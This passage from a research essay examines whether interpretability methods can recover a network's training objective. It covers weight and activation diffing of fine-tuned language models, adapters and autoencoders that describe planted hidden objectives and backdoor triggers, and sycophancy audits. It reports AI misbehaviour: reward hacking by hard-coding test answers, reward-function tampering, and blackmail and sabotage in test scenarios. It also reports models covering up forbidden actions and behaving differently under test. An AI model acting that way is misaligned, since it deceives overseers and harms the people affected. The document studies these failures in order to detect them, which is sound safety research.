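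The 2022 essay covers only model-free algorithms like the one above, and people have disputed how much that leaves out. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. TurnTrout has since withdrawn one argument, that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen any thoughts about it. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning might well strengthen a habit of seeking it.

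Language models often cheat, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, TurnTrout classes this as finding an unintended way to do the task, and reserves "reward optimisation" for an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. One reader replied that the distinction "might not be very natural". It is hard to apply, because a model that games a test and one that pursues reward for its own sake may write the same code.

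TurnTrout's best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic gradually gave Claude more opportunities to cheat, ending with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. Claude rewrote it in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which counts against a strong drive to tamper with the reward. But a model could also choose its ordinary actions to get reward without changing the function, and TurnTrout acknowledges that there are no experimental data on this.

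TurnTrout has said what evidence would show his view is wrong. Someone would have to publish a system that, given a clear choice between extra reward and finishing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal, and its behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward. A Sokoban agent could never meet this test, because it can influence its reward only by moving boxes. Models that understood the reward mechanism and could easily tamper with it, but finished the task instead of tampering, would be good evidence for TurnTrout's view.

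Testing whether a network stores an objective at all requires a different experiment. If researchers could edit one part of an agent so that it competently planned for a different outcome in levels it had never seen, that would be strong evidence that the part was the objective. If every edit only moved a target or broke the planner, the agent would be more accurately described as a set of well-trained habits.

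## Fine-tuned language models compared with their originals

The game agents started from random weights, so researchers looking for a goal had to examine the whole network. Fine-tuning starts with a working language model and trains it further on a narrower set of examples, which leaves much of its behaviour the same. Anyone who has both versions can focus on what changed.

Security analysts do this with software. A company that patches a security flaw rarely describes the flaw in detail, but an analyst who compares the patched binary with the unpatched one can see which instructions changed, and the flaw is usually close by. (Attackers do this too, which is one reason not to put off installing updates.)

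Suppose the age counter had originally tested for `ages[i] > 18`, and a patch changed the test to `ages[i] >= 18`. Only one of the 21 bytes in the machine code shown earlier would differ: the byte at 0B would change from hexadecimal 12 (eighteen) to 11 (seventeen). An analyst who had never seen the program could tell from this that it now counts items equal to 18 and previously didn't. With only the newer file, the analyst would have no reason to single out that byte from the other 20. But comparing the files wouldn't show why the program was patched. The programmer may have made a mistake, or the country may have lowered its voting age from 19 to 18.

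In a software patch, one added instruction shifts everything after it, and a newer compiler may use different registers, so an analyst has to match up the functions in the original and patched files before comparing them. Fine-tuned networks don't need this step, because each weight normally keeps its place. The difficulty is that fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly.

### Two kinds of difference

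The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the original's:

$$\Delta\theta=\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}$$

For the spam filter, this means 58 subtractions. If a developer fine-tunes the filter on new emails, the difference for each word's weight is the sum of all the training steps:

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\sum_t(p_t-y_t)\,x_{t,i}$$

If none of the new emails contains "george", the difference for that weight is exactly zero. A nonzero difference doesn't show whether it came from one large correction or the sum of many small ones.

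A language model has billions of such sums, so researchers often use a smaller kind of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. In the simplest version, the change to a weight matrix is a column $b$ times a row $a^\top$, and its effect on the layer's input $x$ is

$$\Delta W x=b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The layer adds $b$, scaled by how well its input matches $a$, to its output. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but $a$ and $b$ together have 8,192 numbers.

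Researchers can also compare what happens inside the two models as they read the same text. If $h_p(x;\theta)$ is the list of numbers that a model computes at position $p$ of text $x$ in some chosen layer, the difference in internal activity is

$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p(x;\theta_{\text{new}})-h_p(x;\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Comparing the activity of the original and fine-tuned models at one point in a text shows what fine-tuning changed there, which is easier to interpret than a change to billions of weights. But if fine-tuning added a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, the models' activity on ordinary text may hardly differ. The difference between their weights has to contain that behaviour even if nobody knows the phrase.

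### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

It's hard to tell whether a description of a weight difference is right without already knowing what the difference does. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, therefore made thousands of weight differences with known effects. For each of 4,760 topics, they fine-tuned a copy of a small language model to bring up that topic only if the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. When asked whether language models are smart, one copy compared them to basketball stars if the code began with 432, but gave an ordinary answer with any other code.

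They then trained one more adapter, $A$, on 4,660 of these copies. With $A$ added to copy $M_i$, the model had to answer the question $q$, "What topic were you trained on?", and training lowered the loss

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P\big(y_i\mid q,\;M_i\oplus A\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the right topic and $\oplus$ means adding the adapter. Only $A$ changes, so it has to learn something that works across thousands of different weight differences. Goel and colleagues call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

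An AI judge scored answers on 100 held-out topics against the true topic on a five-point scale, and the adapter for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who asked 20 questions and already knew the code. It still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, which its training had not included.

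In a second experiment, each copy learned to write 100 different news stories based on one headline, and a new adapter had to give the headline. This worked too, but neither adapter could do the other's job:

| Qwen3-4B with | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

An auditor would therefore need a prior about the kind of change before choosing an adapter.

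The method also failed to find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three digits instead of the topic, and these got none of 100 right for any of the five models they tried. They suspect that a trigger is harder to recover than the behaviour it sets off. Similarly, a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy and then prints "yes" contains the word "yes" in readable form, but the password is hard to work out from the code.

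The adapter runs on the fine-tuned model without access to the original, so it doesn't strictly compare the two. The original matters only because all the copies started from it. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the adapter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activity they produce.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to broaden this approach by training one adapter on models with many kinds of planted behaviour. For example, twenty-eight of their models answered maths questions correctly only if the user gave a password.

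### A hundred tries at an open question

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) object in *Imprint Reader* that both kinds of adapter readily invent descriptions for fine-tuning that taught the model nothing. They instead retrain a whole copy of the language model Qwen3-14B as a "Reader". They add a weight difference to the Reader, ask it a question that never hints at the subject, such as what knowledge has just changed, and train it to give the right description. In a quarter of the training examples, the weight difference is either zero or random noise, and the Reader has to report that it has learned nothing.

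The task was much harder than naming a hidden topic. Half of the 17,184 items taught the model a specific fact, and Chen and colleagues kept a fact only if the fine-tuned copy could answer questions about it and the original couldn't. The other half taught a habit, and they checked that the model had learned most of these. The Reader had to describe both kinds without being told which kind it was given.

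On new weight differences, at least one of 100 attempts was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. If all the habits were equally easy to read, 16% would mean that about one description in 570 was correct. *Decaf*, the neural decompiler, could make use of 32 guesses because it compiled each one and compared the bytes with the target's. An auditor with 100 descriptions of a weight difference has no equally exact check. Asking both models about each supposed new fact might work, but it would help little with a behaviour that needs an unknown trigger.

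The Reader does get some information from the weights. Chen and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the right description when given the matching weight difference and when given another of the same type. The loss was 0.1255 per token lower with the matching one. That makes each token about $e^{0.1255} \approx 1.13$ times as probable, so a 20-token description would be about twelve times as probable with the right weight difference as with a wrong one. The Reader is evidently better at recognising the right description than at producing it.

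They also used this link in reverse, going from words to weights. They calculated which parts of the original model were relevant to a description, such as "learned to refuse harmful requests", and set 0.5% of the eligible rows of weights to zero. With that description, the model went from refusing 57.9% of harmful requests to refusing 64.1%. With a description of having learned to refuse less, it refused 55.4%. Both effects were small but in the intended direction.

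### Putting a difference in activity into words

Natural language autoencoders start from internal activity instead of weights. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain the training clearly before criticising it. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

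1. The verbaliser receives a list of numbers $h$ from inside the model, in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short phrases about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those phrases and produces a list of numbers $\hat h$.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ as small as possible.

Nobody has to label the activity, because the original numbers are the correct answer. But the two copies could succeed by using a private code, so training begins with ordinary English summaries and penalises the verbaliser for departing far from that style.

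In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) asked whether a verbaliser trained on one model's activity could also describe the difference between two models. They first tested it on word arithmetic. If the numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", mean something like "queen", the verbaliser ought to write "queen". Across four models, it named the expected word in 80 to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

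Blasi Núñez and colleagues then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which the model must hint at a secret word without saying it. Each original model had 20 fine-tuned versions, with one secret word each. The researchers ran each version and its original on prompts unrelated to the game, took the difference in activity, and had the verbaliser describe it four times. For most versions, the secret word appeared in at least one description. The word was easiest to find in the activity on the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's message, so an auditor could find it without asking the model anything. The successes with "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" are less convincing because the verbaliser often mentioned those words for the other versions too.

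A single description was much less reliable. For one Qwen model, the descriptions across all positions named the secret word 9.2% of the time on seven versions held back for testing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the verbaliser further, with a bonus for naming the secret words of six other versions, and the figure rose to 35.8%. The verbaliser seldom named the wrong secrets, so it hadn't simply learned to list common nouns. The same training raised the figure for a Gemma model only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

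Finding the word in a description doesn't establish which rule the model learned, because a model that had learned to talk about the moon at every opportunity might produce "moon" just as a Taboo player would. Some descriptions also mentioned hints or secrets, but mostly at different positions from those that gave the word.

The method did worse on three models that had learned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or recommend extreme sports. An AI agent had to work out what each had learned, and a judge graded its answer out of 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with the verbaliser's descriptions and 1.80 when it could only question the models, using up to five prompts. It averaged 3.18 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about internal activity. The best result, 3.55, came from the activation difference lens, which turns the difference in activations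 into likely words and shows what the model writes when that difference is amplified. The verbaliser's descriptions usually opened with a remark about genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent gave this too much weight.

A comparison also needs two models that are still fairly similar. One version of Qwen was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and the verbaliser built for the original could no longer describe that version's activity properly. An analyst would have similar trouble comparing two releases of a program if programmers had rewritten most of it in between.

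### Comparing a model with its competitors

An outside auditor may not have the original. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a panel of four other companies' models instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on all four at once, which gives a shared collection of features, the "atlas". For the model under audit, they find the linear map $D$ that best predicts its activity $h(x)$ from the active features $z(x)$, and keep what the map can't predict:

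$$r(x)=h(x)-D\,z(x)$$

A second sparse autoencoder then searches this remainder for features. The remainder should contain only what is specific to the new model, because anything the panel's models share should already have been removed.

Wu and Che tested this on two models, Mistral and Qwen, by planting three objectives in each: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing that planets move on Ptolemy's epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature was the one for the planted objective. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked that feature 12th on average, and a method that compares two models at a time ranked it 9th. They didn't run these two methods on Qwen.

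Wu and Che also suppressed the top six features while the models wrote. At full strength, this cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, so the features were involved in producing it. However, they had ranked the features by comparing texts in which the model was already promoting the dessert with texts in which it wasn't. An auditor who had those texts could have discovered the promotion by reading them. The method did find where in the network the promotion came from, which is useful for removing it. Wu and Che describe the experiment as a test on artificially injected behaviours.

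The ordinary Qwen model differed from the panel in a way that nobody had planted. It had unusual features for presenting political questions as matters of law and order, and suppressing them reduced this framing from 100% to 42% of the sampled answers. The same features might not have stood out against a different panel, because the method would treat an objective shared by all the panel's models as normal.

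### Which of two models is the sycophant

GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at Takehi and colleagues' reading test for sycophancy, which was to pick out a language model that agrees with its users even when they are wrong. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same test with three new pairs, and Claude was right in all six attempts.

Both models in a pair were fine-tuned from Gemma 3 270M on the same questions in the same order. Each question included a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B but I'm really not sure". One model learned to give the correct answer and the other to give the suggested one. Claude received both sets of weights but not the original Gemma, so it compared the two fine-tuned models with each other. As in the language test, it could use Python on the weights but couldn't run the models.

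Claude soon noticed that the size of the difference couldn't show which model was which. It then checked how strongly each attention head copies an answer label. Let $e$ be the list of numbers that stands for the label "B", and let $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the matrices that determine what a head passes on from a position it attends to. Gemma uses the same lists for reading words and for scoring its output, so the score

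$$e^\top W_O W_V\,e$$

shows how much a head that reads "B" pushes the model towards answering "B". In one model of each pair, the later heads copied labels much more strongly, and Claude named that model as the sycophant. It gave a confidence of only 70 to 75%, because an honest model has to output labels as well.

The six-out-of-six result is less impressive than it sounds. Claude made the same argument about the same head in both attempts on each pair, so there were only three independent tests, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Kundu also supplied the shared word lists that this calculation requires, and it isn't clear whether Astra had them. The honest models did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so Claude was distinguishing a model that copies the user from one that doesn't, which is easier than recognising flattery in a model that knows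 the right answer.

There was less support for Claude's account of where the sycophancy was located. Kundu measured whether the heads it named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophant, and none did by the standard set in advance. This doesn't quite refute Claude's claim, because the claim was about what those heads copy, not where they attend, and Kundu didn't test it by switching them off. When Claude had a tool for running the models and seeing their attention patterns, it again picked the sycophant six times out of six, and all the heads it named met the standard. Astra had also succeeded on all three of its pairs with such a tool.

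### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Most of these methods produce fluent sentences, which are easy to believe. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training of natural language autoencoders gives little reason to believe the resulting descriptions. The training rewards a description for picking out a state, whether or not it correctly describes what the state does. For example, a description might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right numbers. If so, the second half could be false or missing without lowering the score.

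In a contrasting experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas feature to reach its answer, the replacement would probably have had a different effect. Copying the cheese channels from one maze to another was the same kind of test.

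*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the reconstructor in one published autoencoder could distinguish true descriptions of activity from false ones. The test treated the verbaliser's own description as true. The reconstructor turned each description back into numbers, and the description that produced numbers closer to the real ones won. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activity from other conversations. It won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons against fluent descriptions that changed a single claim to something false. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that result could easily be chance. Rewording the true descriptions without changing their meaning made little difference, so the reconstructor was not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

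These were also the easiest claims to check, because the conversation showed whether they were true. Denamganaï didn't test claims about what the model was planning or why, which matter most to an auditor.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with further training the descriptions became less useful for some tasks, such as revealing how a model solves maths problems without writing out the steps, even while the reconstructions kept improving. This is what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. However, a short final stage of training, in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, made the descriptions more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing used the same rewards and penalties from the start, the descriptions became vague.

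One of their experiments comes close to testing for a motive. They showed a language model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again, to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work this out from the autoencoder's description alone. The judge's accuracy improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the changes that helped elsewhere made much difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activity may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

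The usual advice is to treat a description as a hypothesis and check it another way. This worked for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Šekrst and Geld, descriptions suggested that the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian, and researchers looking for the cause found fine-tuning examples in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the answers. The descriptions had helped them find a fault that nobody had planted. Bazzani and Mossing mention another case, in which researchers used the method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one. Training examples cannot confirm a description like that. Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden objectives, the only known right answers are the ones researchers have planted.

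### What the planted objectives were

Blasi Núñez and colleagues call the secret word part of a "finetuning objective", and Wu and Che call the dessert promotion a "hidden objective". Both are behaviours that researchers trained into a model. In the terms used for the spam filter, a reader who recovers one has learned about the training task, and perhaps the new computation, but not the loss. Kundu's pairs are the clearest example, because the two models' training differed only in the answers they had to give, so Claude can't have told them apart by their loss.

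The case closest to a real goal is a model that other researchers designed to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide this. An AI agent with a natural language autoencoder worked out what was wrong with the model without seeing the training data, which auditors with earlier tools hadn't managed. But the researchers had built the flaw in deliberately, and the result doesn't show how often the agent would find a goal that had formed by accident, or report one that wasn't there.

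Sycophancy shows why recovering a behaviour doesn't settle the objective. Kundu trained the sycophants to imitate: the right output was whatever the user had suggested. But a developer could get the same behaviour without any such examples, by letting the model answer freely and giving it a point whenever the user approves. Suppose that users approve exactly when the model agrees with them, and let $\pi$ be the probability that it gives the suggested answer. Imitation raises $\ln\pi$. Training on approval raises the average reward, which is $\pi$ itself. The two are related by

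$$\nabla_\theta\ln\pi=\frac{1}{\pi}\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi$$

On any one question, both methods push the weights in exactly the same direction on average and differ only in how hard they push. If the model agrees with the user 10% of the time, imitation pushes ten times as hard as the other method. At 90%, they push almost equally hard, and both stop pushing when the model always agrees.

Over many questions, the different strengths would usually add up to somewhat different weights. As with cross-entropy and squared error, an auditor could use this difference only if they knew how each method typically affects the weights, and the size of the training steps could obscure it. Methods that reconstruct a reward from a model's outputs wouldn't help, because they would find a reward for agreement in either case.

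The behaviour also doesn't show what the model has learned to pursue, if anything. Both kinds of training are consistent with a model that copies whichever letter the user mentions, one that defers to the user's opinion, and one that tries to please. For Kundu's sycophants, the evidence favours copying, since the heads that Claude found with the attention tool attend directly to the suggested letter. A user could test this by writing, "I think the answer is B, but I'd be delighted if you proved me wrong." A model that copies letters would still answer B, whereas one that seeks the user's approval would have a reason to give the right answer.

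## What each case loses and when the loss matters

The table below compares the fine-tuned models with the earlier cases. "Given" means the researchers already knew the answer or told the reader, so nobody had to recover it.

| Case | Computation | Training task | Training objective | Learned goal | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped age counter | Yes | None | None | None | Code for the arithmetic, prior for the names |
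| Small transformers turned into programs | Yes, for 17 of 28 tasks | Given | No | None found | Weights, plus a known list of tokens |
| Networks that play simple games | In part | Yes, if the game was famous | Guessed from the game's rules | Not tested | Weights for the layout, prior for the title |
| Mountain car | Yes | Given | No | None found | Weights and one failed episode |
| Language models trained on a reward | No | Given | Roughly | Not tested | Outputs from before and after training |
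| CoinRun agent | No | Given | Given | Guessed from behaviour | Levels with the coin moved |
| Sokoban agent | In part | Given | Given | A plan, and perhaps an objective | Internal activity, weights and edits |
| Fine-tuned language models | In part | Often, for planted behaviours | No | No | Weights or activity, often read by a specially trained model |

Only one row of the table has anything like a recovered training objective, and that reward may not be the one the developers used. Readers also have to guess the names in decompiled code, though they usually guess names more successfully than objectives. The bigger difference is in the consequences of a wrong guess.

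### A wrong name and a wrong objective

Suppose a decompiler renames `adults` to `heavy_parcels` in the age counter. Given the numbers 12, 18 and 40, the function still returns 2. Someone who believes the new name will think the function counts heavy parcels, but can still work out from the code what it will return for any list.

(Language models complicate this, because a name can be part of the input. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude Sonnet 4 into a story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude.)

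A wrong belief about an objective can survive any number of tests. Take a small network that chooses between two delivery routes. It receives each route's length in kilometres, $d$, and its time in minutes, $t$, and picks the route with the lower cost:

$$c=w_1d+w_2t$$

One developer wants the shortest route and another wants the quickest. Each trains a copy of the network on the same thousands of pairs of routes, marking the better route in each pair. All the routes are in a town where vans drive at 50 km/h, so $t=1.2d$. The shorter route is therefore always the quicker one, and both developers mark the same routes. If both copies start with weights of zero, every update changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the ratio 1 to 1.2, and both developers end up with the same network, whose cost is $c=d+1.2t$ apart from its scale.

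| Choice of routes | Shortest | Quickest | The network picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town: A is 10 km in 12 min, B is 15 km in 18 min | A | A | A |
| Town: A is 40 km in 48 min, B is 25 km in 30 min | B | B | B |
| Motorway option: A is 20 km in 24 min, B is 30 km in 18 min | A | B | A |

More tests in the town would never distinguish the two objectives. In the last row, the penalties are 48.8 for A and 51.6 for B, so the network avoids the motorway. The first developer's product works, but the second's wastes six minutes. The network has learned a mixture of the two objectives that neither developer wanted, so it would be wrong to conclude from this row that it minimises distance. It would give up the same 20 km route for a 21 km route that takes 12 minutes.

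### What the network was selected for

Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar question, which is why we call pumping blood the heart's function but not the thumping noise it also makes. In 1973 Larry Wright appealed to history, answering that hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Ruth Millikan worked out a detailed theory of this kind in 1984, in which a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why animals kept producing them.

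Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the system that contains it, so identifying the function doesn't require knowing the part's history. William Harvey found the heart's function in this sense in 1628, when he showed how its pumping keeps blood circulating, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection.

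Interpretability researchers mostly find functions in Cummins's sense. For example, the path channels in the Sokoban network help the agent follow a route. A training objective is part of the history that interests Wright and Millikan, since it helps explain why the weights have the values they do. The same structure can have different histories. In both copies of the delivery network, the weight on time has the same effect, although one developer was selecting for short routes and the other for quick ones.

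Millikan accepts that, under her theory, if molecules happened to form an exact double of a person, the double's heart would pump blood but have no function, because it wouldn't be a copy of any earlier heart. The mountain car network that Claude wrote by hand is a similar case, because no reward selected its weights.

History does sometimes leave marks, of course. Whales still have small hip bones from ancestors that walked. In a network, the clearest marks appear when the developer makes it predict its own score. Some game-playing networks learn to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then plays as well as possible. If the action leads to situation $s'$, accurate estimates obey

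$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

A reader who knows the discount $\gamma$ and the rules of the game can calculate the reward for a move by subtracting the discounted best estimate after the move from the estimate for the move. If the estimate for the move is 8, the best estimate after it is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward is $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$. This works because the network chooses moves using estimates that depend on the reward. If the developer trains a separate network to choose the moves and releases only that one, the release lacks the estimates, much as a binary lacks its symbols after a programmer runs `strip`.

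Functions in Cummins's sense have a different weakness. An observer has to choose which ability to explain, and a determined observer can find a role for almost any part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper warns that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Training did not select those weights for anything, so anyone arguing from "this part helps with X" to "the developers trained the network to do X" should first check whether the same method finds X in an untrained network.

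Selection is much easier to study while it is happening. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This is close to Wright's question, but the researchers can observe the training run itself, which an auditor with only the finished weights can't do.

### Whether a complete account would be enough

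Someone might object that the history doesn't matter if researchers know everything the network computes. The formula $c=d+1.2t$ gives the delivery network's choice for any pair of routes, including motorway routes, so researchers can predict that choice without knowing what either developer wanted.

The objection is right about prediction. People use an objective as a shortcut when they can't follow the computation, and it led to the wrong prediction for both the delivery network and the CoinRun agent.

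But the formula doesn't show whether avoiding the motorway is a mistake. Millikan can say that a diseased heart malfunctions because it fails to do what earlier hearts were selected for. Critics of Cummins point out that his account makes this harder to say, since a heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation and so seems to have no function to fail at. Similarly, a complete description of a network covers its faults and successes in the same way, and the standard for telling them apart has to come from somewhere else.

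An auditor needs to judge a network by the purpose the developer had in mind. The training objective is evidence about that purpose, but it may be poor evidence if the developer chose it badly. Kundu's mountain car earned points for moving right, yet anyone would call it a failure for missing the flag.

A complete account of a network's current weights is also little help in predicting how further training will change them. Suppose both developers continue training with routes that include motorways. The first developer's training won't change the choice in the last row. The second's will raise the weight on time until it is more than 1.67 times the weight on distance, and the network will then take the motorway. An engineer who understood the current network perfectly but didn't know which developer had trained it couldn't predict which would happen.

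For the sake of the objection, the discussion so far has assumed a full account of a network's mechanisms, which nobody has for a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for one. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this has proved difficult, and that the team has moved towards work that should help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

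Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A blunter talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, dismisses ambitious reverse engineering as useless for studying models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The method that worked was subtracting the model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another.

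Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same network size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

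If Cammarata is right, the objection becomes much stronger, but there would still be a gap between understanding most neurons and predicting what they do together in an unfamiliar situation. testingthewaters (2026) makes a related point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Cammarata's company, Goodfire. testingthewaters praises the work but recalls that people wanted to reverse engineer networks partly to anticipate bad behaviour. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. That is impressive as an average, but a behaviour that appears in one conversation out of a million would barely affect an average, and it might depend on the removed activations.

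### Two ways to pass the same test

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that a good test result can hide an important difference in training. Their tests put Claude in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 they started from did so about 22% of the time, averaged across the three behaviours.

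They first tried training on cases like the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation brought the rate down to about 3%. Nearly tripling the training text, to about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

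Kutasov and colleagues then got the same result from just 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user has an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking the rules. The assistant gives advice but faces no temptation and takes no action itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% in a version where Claude hadn't rewritten the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

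The two kinds of training produced about the same test score, but not equally good models. On a separate automated audit, the model trained on giving advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider that kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. An auditor would have had no reason to prefer either model from the test results alone, but could have made a sensible guess about which was better if they also knew what each had learned from.

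Both models learned by imitating example answers but saw different examples, so the missing information would be what this report calls the training task. The training task was also the missing information in CoinRun. Not knowing a network's training data is probably at least as worrying as not knowing its objective.

Other training carried over too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. The released models fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on cases like the test. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments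 because the two models differ in many other ways.

We can't conclude that Anthropic knows how to make good behaviour carry over. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't try.

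### When a missing objective is harmless and when it is costly

The missing objective does no harm in the three-line program that finds the most frequent letter. Its inputs are short strings, and everyone agrees on the right answer. Whether its developers used cross-entropy or squared error makes no difference to anyone who uses it on such strings.

Some repairs don't require knowing the objective, even in a much larger network. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small Qwen language model better at maths by editing its weights. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the model's score on a standard set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goedecke explains that the model had been getting stuck in loops after about 32,000 tokens, so it failed any problem that needed a longer answer, even though it wasn't bad at maths. Astra made the repair by writing Python programs, as Honnibal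 points out, and hardly anyone could have done it just by reading the numbers. But Astra didn't need to know how Qwen's developers had scored the model, because endless repetition is clearly a fault.

The objective becomes valuable when people can't follow the computation and have to predict what the network will do somewhere new, or when somebody plans to train it further. It matters most for a model that behaves well under test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has learned to avoid causing harm, and a 10% chance that it has learned to please whoever is grading it. If both hypotheses predict good behaviour in every test, Bayes' rule gives

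$$\frac{P(\text{grader}\mid\text{tests})}{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{tests})}=\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

The auditor can run a thousand more tests of the same kind and will still be 10% suspicious. Knowing that the developers had rewarded the model for impressing graders would raise that figure, and knowing that they had trained it on very different examples might lower it. Neither fact would be conclusive, because the learned goal can differ from the training objective. The model's written reasoning is also evidence, but Lindsey warns that it may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

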